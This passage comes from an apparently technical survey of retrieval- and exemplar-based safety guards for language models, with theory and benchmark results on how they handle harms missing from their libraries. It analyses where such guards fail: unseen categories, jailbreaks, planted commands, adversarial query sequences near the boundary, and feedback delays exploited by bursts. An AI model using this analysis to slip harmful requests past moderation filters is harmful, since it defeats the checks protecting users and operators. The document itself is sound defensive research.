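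Basu and colleagues acknowledge that a purely local method may do badly in regions with few training examples. They suggest first learning an embedding from the whole dataset, so that even these regions get useful vectors, but they leave the formal analysis to later work. In their test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a small network reached 82.8% accuracy when they tuned it on the images retrieved for each query, compared with 65.8% after ordinary training. This is strong evidence for retrieval when relevant examples exist, but every class in the standard split they used has training images, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a missing class.

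They also analyze models that take the query and the retrieved examples together as input, which is closer to how Class-RAG works. For one family of these models, based on kernel methods, their bound requires the number of retrieved examples to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the training set's size, whereas Class-RAG always retrieves four.

Later theory avoids the problem by changing the standard of comparison. *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models* (2024) measures a model's error relative to the best predictor that uses the same data store. More training makes the retriever better at picking from what is stored, and the bound on its error falls. But if the store has nothing about gambling, the best predictor that uses it may also fail on gambling requests, so a guard could come close to this standard and still miss the whole category.

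### When old exemplars mislead

The guard lacks information about a category that is absent from its library. After a policy change, such as the bank's ban on investment advice, it has plenty of information, but that information is out of date and the covariate shift assumption no longer holds.

Kpotufe and Martinet allow for small changes of this kind. If the chance of harm differs by at most ε between the library and the traffic for every text, their bound grows by

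2C(2ε)^(1+β)

where C and β come from the margin condition. Suppose a revised guideline shifts each text's chance of an unsafe label by at most 5 percentage points. With the smallest C that the condition allows, the extra error is at most 4 percentage points if β = 1, and 0.16 if β = 3. When few texts are borderline, a small shift rarely moves one across the line.

The ban on investment advice changes the affected questions from certainly safe to certainly unsafe, so ε is 1. The extra term is then above 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the ban affects only a few questions.

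The guard can also err more often after the ban than it would on an absent category. On an absent category, any guard errs on half of the unseen region, averaged over the two worlds. After the ban, a guard with many old exemplars nearby errs on nearly all investment questions, and adding more exemplars with old labels makes those errors more certain. If 2% of a library of 7,050 exemplars are investment questions labeled safe, that is 141 exemplars, and a majority vote would usually change only once more than 141 new unsafe exemplars were spread over the same questions.

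Two further examples from Ben-David and colleagues show that giving more weight to exemplars that resemble current traffic can make a guard perform worse. Exemplars are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and traffic occurs only in a short stretch at the right-hand end. The exemplars in that stretch are unsafe, those in a stretch twice as long just before it are safe, and the rest are unsafe. The guard may use only a single cutoff, labeling everything to the left "unsafe" and everything to the right "safe".

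When the guard is trained on the whole library, it puts its cutoff where the safe stretch begins and gets every live query wrong. Weighting the exemplars to match the traffic moves the cutoff to the far right, and the guard gets every query right. In the second example, the library and the texts in the traffic are the same, but the correct label of the live queries has changed to safe, so the guard now gets every query right without the weighting and every query wrong with it. A kNN guard always relies on the exemplars closest to the query, so it behaves like the reweighted guard in both cases. The operator can't know which case applies without some labels made under the new policy.

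## How do these guards perform on harms their library lacks?

We can't tell from the theorems how often a guard will catch a category of harm its library lacks, so we need experiments, and few have measured this directly. Researchers usually test exemplar guards on a new dataset, longer text or another language, and they rarely remove a whole category of harm from the library first. The kNNGuard tests cover six domains, but they don't measure this either, because Abdelfattah and colleagues gave the guard a separate library for each domain.

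### Class-RAG on two new datasets

In the most detailed experiments, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Class-RAG, their retrieve-then-judge guard, on two datasets of image-generator prompts from outside its library. The guard's training texts and original exemplars all came from a third such dataset, CoPro, on which it had a perfect AUPRC.

The smaller dataset, UD, has 1,008 test texts, which the team thinks resemble CoPro's. The larger one, I2P++, has 20,879 test texts and combines unsafe prompts from the I2P collection with photograph captions, which the team assumed were all safe. The 4,703 I2P prompts make up about 16% of the full dataset, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.16.

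| Guard | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on UD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained on CoPro without exemplars | 0.165 | 0.867 |
| WPIE, a small moderation classifier with no library | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Class-RAG, original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG, no exemplars in the prompt | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Class-RAG, original library plus 1,691 exemplars | 0.791 | 0.985 |

With its original library, Class-RAG did only slightly better than chance on I2P++ and worse than WPIE. Adding 1,691 exemplars from outside CoPro raised its I2P++ score from 0.229 to 0.791 without any retraining. On UD it started at 0.917, so it had less room to improve.

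Poorly matched exemplars may be worse than none. In a separate test that varied the number of exemplars in the judge's prompt, the guard scored higher on both datasets with none than with exemplars from the original library, perhaps because the judge no longer had to compare each query with four largely unrelated texts. But the Llama-3-8B baseline also works without exemplars and scored only 0.165 on I2P++, so differences in training and prompt format matter too.

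When the library does contain relevant exemplars, the judge needs very few. It reached an AUPRC of 0.795 on I2P++ with one safe and one unsafe exemplar, 0.791 with two of each, and 0.839 with four of each.

In the earlier test with reversed labels, only 12.3% of the unsafe texts changed to safe, which suggests that the judge recognizes many harms without the library's help. But the judge had seen these kinds of harm in training, so the test doesn't show how it would handle an absent category.

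### How new the harms in I2P++ were

The jump from 0.229 to 0.791 measures adaptation to a new dataset more than to a new category. Chen's team took the added exemplars from the validation splits of I2P++ and UD, the same collections that supplied the test texts. The harms were also not new. The team's categories for CoPro are self-harm, shocking content, harassment, sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity, and the team describes I2P as one of several benchmarks for harms such as self-harm, illegal activity, sexual content and graphic violence.

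I2P++ also lets a guard classify texts by style rather than harm, because all its unsafe texts come from one source and all its safe texts from another. Once the library contains texts from both sources, the guard can get the right answer by matching a query to exemplars written in the same style.

Building the added library of 1,691 texts also required 9,264 labeled validation texts. The team grouped these into clusters, discarded every cluster with only one text and kept a central text from each of the others. An operator who has just discovered a new harm would have far fewer examples, and this procedure might discard them as too rare.

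The paper also reports results on a split called "OOD_test", presumably for "out of distribution". The split might contain new categories, but Chen and colleagues don't define it. Class-RAG and the Llama-3-8B baseline both scored 1.000 on its unaltered texts, so those texts couldn't have shown a benefit from the library.

### Why the size curve is not an error rate

Chen's team also measured how the guard improved as they added more of the new exemplars. The averages in this table cover the plain test set and eight altered versions of it.

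| Exemplars added | I2P++, plain | I2P++, average | UD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

One cell in the paper lists the last I2P++ average as 0.912, but the nine scores it is meant to average have a mean of about 0.68. The first 212 exemplars produced 60% of the total gain in the I2P++ average.

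AUPRC measures only how well a guard ranks texts, while the error rate in the theorems also depends on the threshold. So 1 − AUPRC can't be treated as that error, and these figures can't be read as a learning curve. For example, if a guard gives every text in I2P++ the same score, its AUPRC is about 0.16 at any threshold, but its error rate is 16% if the threshold lets everything through and 84% if it blocks everything. AUPRC also varies with the share of harmful texts, so these scores wouldn't carry over to live traffic.

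The curve's shape doesn't match the theorems' rates either. If the error fell as a power of n, each doubling of the library would reduce it by the same percentage, but the three doublings from 212 to 1,691 exemplars reduced 1 − AUPRC by 11%, 5% and 24%. It isn't clear what n should be, since the 7,050 original exemplars stayed in the library throughout. The team also made the smaller sets by clustering the full set of 1,691, so they are summaries of it, not random samples.

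### kNNGuard on longer texts

Ronchetti's November 2026 audit of kNNGuard tests the guard on a new format. Its harmful-content tests vary the length of the prompts but keep the harms the same. Ronchetti ran the guard with two language models on short prompts of up to 256 tokens, medium prompts of up to 1,000, and long prompts of up to about 6,500.

With a library of short texts, the hidden-state vote's AUROC fell as prompts got longer, from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.682 on medium ones and 0.554 on long ones. The 95% confidence interval for long prompts runs from 0.501 to 0.601, so the vote may have been hardly better than guessing on them.

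Ronchetti then changed only the guard's library. The table gives the AUROC on long texts for detecting harmful content and for detecting hallucinations, which here means answers that a given passage doesn't support. Each library has 100 exemplars.

| Library | Harmful content, hidden states | Harmful content, sentence embeddings | Hallucination, hidden states | Hallucination, sentence embeddings |
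|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| Half short, half long | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.570 | 0.476 |
| Long texts | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.607 | 0.489 |

For harmful content, the library of long texts brought the hidden-state vote almost back to its level on short prompts. The mixed library also helped, but it slightly lowered the combined guard's AUROC on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 with one language model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. Ronchetti attributes this drop to the guard's rescaling step, which mixes the statistics of short and long texts when the library contains both. Keeping two libraries and choosing between them by prompt length avoids the problem.

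Long prompts are difficult partly because the guard compresses a whole document into one vector. Ronchetti also had the guard read the hidden state at every 256th token, score each one against the library of long texts and average the two highest scores. This raised the AUROC on long harmful-content prompts from 0.722 to 0.828.

The library made almost no difference to the sentence-embedding vote on hallucinations. The vote's AUROC stayed between about 0.46 and 0.56 at every length and with every library, and an embedding model that could process the whole text didn't help. Supported and unsupported answers can be worded almost identically, and the vectors don't capture whether an answer agrees with the passage. If a new harm also depends on how the parts of a text fit together, storing examples of it probably won't help a guard that relies on sentence embeddings.

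The hidden-state vote was almost perfect at this task on short texts but close to guessing on long ones. Length may not be the only reason, because Ronchetti drew the short library from one of the benchmark's six source datasets and the long library from two others. On medium texts, the AUROC was 0.710 with the short library, 0.649 with the long one and 0.853 with the mixed one. Ronchetti attributes these differences to the many medium texts whose lengths fall between those of the two libraries, but a mismatch between sources could have the same effect.

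An operator can also handle new formats by changing the embedding space. *UniGuard* trained its guard on the same cases in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and the record of an agent's actions. This training moved different versions of a case closer together in the embedding space, so one exemplar there might cover more formats.

### Guards on held-out datasets

Prototype guards, which compare a query with the average safe text and the average unsafe text, have faced stricter tests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. He held out each dataset in turn, built guards from the other 17, and tested them on the held-out one. The prototype guard labeled 76.0% of the held-out texts correctly, while a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states labeled 81.8% correctly.

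Six of the datasets contain only malicious texts, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful texts the guard caught.

| Held-out dataset | Content | Prototype guard | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Commands planted in the output of software tools | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 94.4% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 84.0% | 79.4% |
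| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 36.5% | 55.8% |
| LLMail | Commands planted in emails | 34.0% | 71.4% |

On the five datasets with only harmless texts, the prototype guard passed 92.7% to 99.9% of the texts in each, so its main problem with unfamiliar data was missed harms rather than false alarms. The kind of harm doesn't predict the catch rate well. The guard caught 94.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 38.2% of those in HarmBench, and it caught every planted command in InjecAgent but only a third of those in LLMail.

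Fomin doesn't report how the prototype guard did on familiar datasets, so we can't tell how much its performance dropped on unfamiliar ones. The linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 when its training data included texts from every dataset to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out. Even when the classifier ranked texts well, a fixed threshold could misclassify them, because the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. kNNGuard's AUROC figures don't reflect this problem, since AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

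Fomin's explanation for the gap between the two kinds of test also applies to kNN guards. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so a guard can label those texts correctly by recognizing their dataset. A separate classifier could identify a text's dataset from the language model's hidden states 89% of the time. Texts also resemble others from their own dataset more than texts from elsewhere, with an average embedding similarity of 0.635 versus 0.545. If the library includes texts from the query's own dataset, they will therefore often be its nearest neighbors. I2P++ also allows a guard to infer the label from a text's source.

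In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the drop for prototypes by computing them from one dataset and testing them on others. These are the F1 scores with Llama-8B.

| Prototypes from | Tested on Aegis | Tested on ToxicChat | Tested on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.1% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| ToxicChat | 71.0% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
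| WildGuardMix | 85.1% | 69.2% | 88.0% |

F1 depends on the share of harmful texts, so scores are comparable only within a column. In each column, prototypes from another dataset scored 5 to 21 points lower than those from the test's own dataset. The datasets differ in style and labeling as well as in the harms they contain. For example, ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot, while WildGuardMix includes deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training. We can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from each difference.

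A guard's performance also depends on the language model that produces its hidden states. With prototypes from WildGuardMix, the base version of Llama-8B had an F1 of 82.6% on that dataset and averaged 77.7% on seven others. The instruction-tuned version had 88.0% and averaged 88.3%. With the same labeled examples, tuning therefore improved the score by about 5 points on the familiar dataset and 11 on the unfamiliar ones. Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that instruction-tuned models have usually had safety training. The hidden states can thus contain knowledge of harm that isn't in the guard's library, which is how a real guard can do better on unseen harms than the two-world argument implies.

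### Guards in other languages

Fomin's prototype guard caught 36.5% of the multilingual jailbreak dataset, which is the clearest result on languages for an exemplar-based guard. But besides its languages, the dataset was new to the guard in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of language.

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation in Export Control*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested the effect of changing only the language of a query. Their guard averages the embeddings of 86 Japanese questions about export control and refuses any query too far from that average. They translated 34 off-topic queries into English, and the guard refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on which of five embedding models it used.

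These high figures don't show that a library of harms would work across languages. The guard of Rzepka and colleagues stores allowed topics and refuses everything else, so it could refuse an English query simply for being in English. An embedding model made only for Japanese reached 100%, which fits this explanation. The test included no English questions about export control, so it can't show whether the guard would have accepted them. In a kNN guard that stores both safe and harmful exemplars, a harmful request in an unfamiliar language could land closer to the safe ones, and the guard would let it through.

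### Tests that remove a whole category

Another of Fomin's experiments comes closest to testing an absent category, though it used the linear classifier rather than an exemplar guard. Fomin removed every dataset of one broad type from the training data. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% when only the test dataset was removed to 44.6% when both datasets of harmful requests were removed. Accuracy barely changed for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) and planted commands (62.3% to 61.6%).

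The large drop occurred where datasets of the same type had similar hidden states, so each helped the classifier with the other. Removing datasets together caused little further loss when they had given each other little help. Small drops therefore don't mean the classifier handled those categories well, since it still missed about 30% of jailbreaks and 38% of planted commands.

These categories are also much broader than gambling. "Harmful requests" covers many subjects, some of which probably also appear in the jailbreak datasets that stayed in the training data. To estimate the effect roughly, we can replace the invented 20% with 44.6% in the earlier recall example, where the absent category makes up 4% of harmful queries. Total recall is then 93.0%, and the absent category accounts for about a third of the misses.

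A language model that judges with examples in its prompt may depend less on whether those examples cover the right category. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for stopping misbehaving AI agents, removing all examples of one category from a judge's prompt lowered the judge's score by only 0.02 on average. The judge used a fixed set of examples instead of retrieving them, so the result is only indirect evidence about retrieval-based guards like Class-RAG.

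Some studies of kNN guards don't test them on unfamiliar data. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) compares seven classifiers that use sentence embeddings. On familiar data, a kNN rule with k = 5 had the highest precision, 96.3%, and the lowest recall, 86.0%. It missed 14% of harmful prompts even though its threshold was only 0.25, which means two unsafe neighbors were enough to flag a prompt if the five votes counted equally. The paper tests only its best overall model on unfamiliar data, and that model is a set of boosted decision trees with a recall of 95.9%.

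The missing experiment would take little effort, since a plain kNN rule needs no retraining for it. An operator whose exemplars have category labels can delete one category, keep the threshold the same, and measure how many texts of that kind the guard still catches. Repeating the test for each category would show where the guard depends most on its own exemplars. However, an operator can only remove categories that people have already recognized, and the embedding model has probably seen many examples of them. The guard may do worse on a harm that is new to the embedding model too.

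## How fast can a growing library catch up with harms that keep appearing?

Once someone recognizes a new harm, the operator can store an example of it. How much one example helps depends mainly on how the guard counts votes.

### One new exemplar against twelve old ones

Suppose a bank's operator stores its first gambling exemplar, labeled unsafe. The guard uses k = 13, like kNNGuard, and the other 12 neighbors of the next gambling request are safe texts about other subjects. If every neighbor has an equal vote, the guard labels the request safe by twelve votes to one, even when the request is an exact copy of the new exemplar. The operator needs seven gambling exemplars among the 13 neighbors for the guard to label the request unsafe.

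kNNGuard's weighting by 1/distance helps close matches. If the new exemplar is at distance d_new from the request and the 12 safe ones are all at distance d_old, the risk score is

score = (1/d_new) / (1/d_new + 12/d_old) = d_old / (d_old + 12·d_new)

If the safe texts are at a distance d_old of 0.5 from a request, the request scores 0.68 when it is 0.02 from the new exemplar, but only 0.29 when it is 0.1 away. The score exceeds a threshold of 0.5 only when the request is within d_old/12, or about 0.04, of the exemplar.

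The table shows how many exemplars a new category needs near the request, again with the remaining neighbors safe and at distance 0.5.

| Distance from the request to the new exemplars | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Any distance, equal votes | 2 | 3 | 7 |

A small k lets a new category in quickly, but it also gives each wrong label more power.

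A single exemplar can decide the classification of texts farther from it when the rest of the library is far away. On the longer texts in Ronchetti's hallucination tests, the average neighbor distance was 0.84 to 0.87, so one exemplar could decide the result within a distance of about 0.07, which is still a small area.

kNNGuard's standard library has 50 places for unsafe exemplars, which is enough for only seven categories at seven exemplars each. As new harms accumulate, the operator has to enlarge the library or delete exemplars of older harms.

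### The cost in false alarms

An operator with only one example could store seven copies of it. The copies would outvote the other six neighbors whenever the example is closer to the request than any safe text is. In the case above, this extends the example's reach from a cosine distance of 0.04 to 0.5. Straight-line distance grows with the square root of cosine distance, so the radius becomes about 3.5 times as large. If the traffic there varies in five directions, the larger region contains about 500 times as much traffic.

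Some of that traffic is harmless, such as "Where can I get help for a gambling problem?" Even a single unsafe exemplar can cause false alarms on questions very close to it. A harmless question at distance 0.03 from the exemplar scores 0.58, so the guard blocks it.

Storing a harmless gambling text with the label safe reduces this problem. If that text is also at distance 0.03 from the question, the score falls to 0.38 and the guard lets the question through. A real gambling request at distance 0.02 from the unsafe exemplar and 0.1 from the safe one still scores 0.61. Adding exemplars in contrasting pairs therefore lowers recall only slightly here.

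Lowering the threshold is a less targeted solution. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 triples the new exemplar's reach, to 0.125, but also triples the reach of every other isolated unsafe exemplar in the library.

### How many examples new threats took in experiments

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how many examples a defense needs to counter a new jailbreak technique. The system retrieves the four stored examples most similar to the user's prompt and shows them to the chatbot before it answers, rather than using a separate guard. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the store begins with 50,000 ordinary harmful requests.

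With only four examples of the relevant technique in the prompt, jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time on average across three chatbots.

The store needed slightly more examples, because the search has to find the right ones among all the others. The minimum is four, since the search returns four. For two of the three techniques, the search was almost always right once the store had 8 to 16 examples of the technique. This held for stores of 500 to 50,000 examples, so a large library doesn't seem to make a new threat much harder to add. Accuracy was lower for the third technique, which the team attributes to similar prompts already in the store.

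In the main tests, the team added 100 examples per technique. The techniques' average success rates fell from 13.3% to 0%, from 58.3% to 9.7%, and from 53.4% to 20.4%. For the third technique, the rate on one chatbot fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%, even though this was one of the two techniques for which retrieval worked almost perfectly. More examples probably wouldn't have helped that chatbot much, because it already had relevant ones and didn't always follow them.

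Examples of one jailbreak technique also did little against another, lowering its success rate from 53.4% to 42.5%. A fixed set of general examples lowered it to 40.6%.

These results apply best to new wording and formats. The chatbots mostly refused the same harmful requests when users worded them plainly, so the added examples only had to help detect disguised versions. The examples and test prompts also used the same techniques, so the test prompts probably resembled the examples more than real attacks would. Average scores on coding, mathematics and general knowledge tests fell only slightly or rose, but those tests contain few harmless prompts that look harmful, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

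*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of known attacks to infer both the request behind a jailbreak and the strategy that disguises it. The operator can add newly discovered strategies without retraining. In tests, the system made strong jailbreaks much less effective while refusing few harmless queries. Because it separates the request from its disguise, one example of a strategy might help with many different harms. But if the request is about gambling, the system still needs a way to identify it as something the bank forbids.

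### Estimating what is still missing

An operator can add known harms one by one, but also needs to know how much harmful traffic belongs to categories nobody has found yet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an answer from a simple count:

estimated missing mass = categories seen exactly once / n

Suppose moderators find 500 harmful queries in a random sample of traffic and sort them into 30 categories, 15 of which appear only once. Then an estimated 15/500, or about 3%, of harmful queries belong to categories missing from the sample. This share is a in the earlier formula for recall.

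This works because a query removed at random from the 500 can stand in for the next query to arrive. Its category is missing from the other 499 only if that category appeared once, which has a probability of 15/500. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives the exact version: the expected missing mass after n draws equals the expected number of categories seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

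They also show that the count's variance is at most the expected number of categories seen once plus twice the expected number seen twice. If four categories appear twice, the standard deviation is at most about 4.8 categories, or roughly one percentage point on an estimate of 3%.

The count has to come from the original sample, before anyone selects exemplars, because a selection method like Class-RAG's discards the single texts that the estimate is based on. Counting only the harmful queries that the guard caught would also give too low a figure, because a guard tends to miss harm in categories its library lacks. At the 2.7% rate of harm in the Bluesky sample, someone would have to label about 18,500 randomly chosen texts to find 500 harmful ones.

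### Long tails shrink slowly

Whether a larger library closes the gap depends on how much of the harm falls in rare categories. Suppose the j-th most common category has a frequency proportional to j^(−s). The smaller s is, the more of the harm falls in rare categories.

A library of n random harmful texts usually includes the categories it can expect to see at least once, which are those up to a rank of about n^(1/s). The categories beyond rank R have a total frequency proportional to R^(−(s−1)). Substituting n^(1/s) for R gives

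missing mass ∝ n^(−(s−1)/s)

The table uses the precise form of this result, a theorem by Samuel Karlin that Ben-Hamou and colleagues restate.

| s | Missing at n = 100 | At n = 1,000 | At n = 10,000 | Growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 20% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 51% | 35% | 24% | 64 times |

Making the library 100 times larger cuts the missing mass tenfold at s = 2 but only about twofold at s = 1.2. Operators facing a long tail of rare harms would do better to search for those harms deliberately than to keep sampling at random.

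An operator can estimate s from the same log. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that the share of observed categories seen only once approaches 1/s as the sample grows. In the example, this share is 15/30, which suggests s = 2. If the sample doubles, their formula predicts about 12 new categories, and the missing mass should fall from 3% to about 2.1%. These forecasts are rough with only 30 categories, and they depend on how finely moderators divide the categories. Splitting gambling into sports bets, card games and lotteries may leave more categories with a single example.

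*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass can reliably keep the relative error small for every possible pattern of frequencies.

The 2015 paper attributes the difficulty to light tails, where frequencies drop so fast that almost nothing is missing and a tiny error is large in relative terms. The Good–Turing estimate works for frequencies that follow a power law, as in the table. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) proves that the estimate's relative error shrinks like n^(−1/(2s)) and that no estimator can do better for all power laws. Halving the relative error takes 16 times as many texts at s = 2, but only about five times as many at s = 1.2. The missing mass is therefore easier to estimate when the tail is longer, even though a longer tail is harder to cover.

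### Why a changing world breaks the estimate

All of this assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. A scam that starts in June isn't in a log from May, so it doesn't affect the count. The estimate could stay at 3% while 20% of June's harmful queries belong to new categories.

Copying causes a different error by making new categories look rarer in the log than they are. If a new kind of request spreads on a forum and 50 people send it on the same day, the category enters the log with 50 examples and never counts as seen once.

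An operator can check for such changes by comparing the estimate made at the end of May with the share of June's harmful queries that belong to categories absent from the May log. If that share is well above the estimate, traffic is changing faster than the count can show.

### Guarantees for traffic in any order

Online learning theory doesn't require queries to come from a fixed distribution. In its standard setting, a guard labels each query as it arrives, then learns the correct label and stores the query with that label. *Online nearest neighbor classification* (Dasgupta and So, 2023) studies the nearest-neighbor rule with k = 1 in this setting, assuming that each text has one correct label that never changes.

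Their main tool is a group of texts that all lie closer to each other than to any text with the opposite label. These groups resemble the cells narrower than γ in the earlier guarantee. Once the guard has stored one text from a group, it classifies every later query from that group correctly, so it makes at most one mistake per group, whatever order the queries arrive in.

If r such tight groups cover all traffic, the guard makes at most r mistakes in total, so its average error after N queries is at most r/N. With 500 groups, it makes at most 500 mistakes, even if someone chooses the queries to cause as many as possible. Each new category adds at most as many mistakes as it has groups.

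Without a gap between safe and unsafe texts, the guarantee can fail completely. Dasgupta and So give an example on a line where everything from 0 upward is unsafe and everything below 0 is safe. The queries are −1/3, 1/9, −1/27, 1/81 and so on. Each query's nearest neighbor is the one just before it, which has the opposite label, so the guard makes a mistake every time, even though it learns the correct label after each query.

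An attacker would need extreme precision to do this, because the tenth query is only 1/59,049 from the boundary and changing a word usually moves an embedding much farther than that. Still, an attacker who can test many wordings could find a long series of mistakes near the boundary.

### What smoothed sequences restore

Dasgupta and So rule out this kind of precision by assuming a smoothed sequence. An opponent can choose a new distribution for every query, but can't make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed base distribution. If σ = 0.1, for example, each query has at most a 10% chance of landing in a region that holds 1% of the base distribution. The guard's average error then goes to zero, provided almost no texts lie exactly on the boundary.

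Dasgupta and So (2024), in *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule*, extend this result to more kinds of sequences and boundaries. For smoothed sequences in suitably regular spaces, they also bound the speed. Apart from small corrections,

average error ≤ constant × (1/σ)^(b/(b+1)) × N^(−1/(b+1))

where b is the dimension of the boundary between safe and unsafe texts. If texts vary in 10 directions and the boundary is smooth, b is 9. Halving the bound then takes 1,024 times as many queries, and an opponent with σ = 0.1 makes it about eight times as large as one with σ = 1.

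A sudden new harm can make the bound useless. If gambling requests rise from one in a million under the base distribution to 5% of traffic, 1/σ must be at least 50,000, which multiplies the bound by about 17,000. The theorem doesn't cover a category with zero probability under the base distribution. The guard may still do well in these cases, because the limit of one mistake per group doesn't depend on smoothing.

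The theory also assumes that every stored label is correct. A nearest-neighbor rule keeps using every exemplar in its library, so one with a wrong label can cause errors on many later queries. Operators therefore need to vet exemplars from live traffic before storing them.

### The cost of delay

Real operators don't learn the correct label immediately after each query. Suppose one new category appears each week, users send 500 queries a day in that category, and the operator takes two days to notice it and add enough exemplars. Then

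500 queries a day × 2 days = 1,000 unscreened queries per category

Over a year, this adds up to 52,000 queries. The total doesn't depend on the library's size, so a library of a million exemplars has the same problem as one of 100 if neither covers the new category. Cutting the lag to two hours would lower the number of queries per category to about 42.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) find in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds to a learner's excess loss when the data are random, but multiplies it when an opponent chooses the data. For example, suppose the labels for the 500 clusters each arrive 1,000 queries late. If the clusters are mixed at random, the library is always 1,000 queries behind, which adds at most 1,000 mistakes in total. An opponent who sends each cluster's queries in one burst can cause 1,000 mistakes per cluster, or 500,000 in total. New harms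 that appear one after another are closer to these bursts than to a random mix.

The harm also depends on who sends the unscreened queries. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a deployment where the developer patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. Someone who finds a jailbreak might get only a few useful queries in before the patch, because a real misuse attempt also involves a lot of other work. A thousand queries spread across many curious people may therefore do less damage than a thousand from one person planning misuse. But even a short lag is too long if a single answer can cause serious harm.

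Part of the lag is the time it takes to notice the category. If moderators label a random 1% of traffic, about 100 gambling requests arrive before they see one. At 500 gambling requests a day, that takes about five hours, but at five a day it takes 20 days. If the guard needs seven exemplars and the operator stores only real requests, collecting them takes about 700 gambling requests. The operator can avoid most of that wait by writing six paraphrases of the first request, although users may word their requests in ways the operator didn't think of.

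## Can a guard tell that it has no relevant exemplar?

Labeling random texts finds rare categories slowly because most of the texts are familiar. A guard could instead send people the queries that are far from everything in its library to label. The simplest test measures the distance from the query to its k-th nearest exemplar. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the guard abstains, giving no label and passing the query to a slower or stricter check.

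In the office library with k = 3, the third neighbor of the password request is at distance 0.20, and the third neighbor of the gambling request is at 1.00. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would vote on the first request and abstain on the second. The threshold is hard to choose because distances vary between embedding models, topics and libraries.

### Setting the threshold with safe traffic

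An operator can set the threshold with m safe texts from live traffic that are not in the library. The guard computes the k-th-neighbor distance for each of them and compares a new query with the results:

p = (1 + number of held-out texts at least as far from the library as the query) / (m + 1)

The guard abstains when p is at most a chosen level t. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* why the guard then abstains on a safe query from the same traffic with probability at most t. If the query is safe, its distance and the m held-out distances are m + 1 draws from one distribution, so the query is equally likely to have any rank among them. Statisticians call this method conformal calibration.

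Suppose m is 99 and t is 5%. If two held-out texts are at least as far from the library as the gambling request, p is 3/100, which is below t, so the guard abstains. The guard abstains on a safe query only if that query is among the five farthest from the library in the group of 100 made up of the query and the 99 held-out texts, which happens 5% of the time.

Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one needs no assumption about smoothness, borderline texts or dimension. It does need enough held-out texts, because p can't be lower than 1/(m + 1). A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 texts, and 0.1% requires at least 999. The guarantee fails when safe traffic changes, such as when a bank launches a product and customers start asking about it.

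The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 held-out texts, about one operator in 20 would have an actual false-alarm rate above 9%. With 999, the rate typically stays within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for an operator's own held-out set with a chosen confidence, but they can miss more unusual texts.

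### Calibration does not limit missed harms

The calibration uses only safe texts, so it controls only how often the guard flags safe queries. A new harm can lie close to safe exemplars. For example, an accounts department might routinely ask for help to "write an email telling a supplier that our bank details have changed", but an impostor could make the same request to commit fraud. If the library holds many safe business emails and nothing about invoice fraud, the guard won't flag the impostor's request as unfamiliar.

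The overlap between safe text and a new harm limits every detector, whatever score it uses:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(safe text, new harm)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If it is 0.3 in the embedding space, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 35% of the new harm. The operator can't estimate this distance for a harm that nobody has seen.

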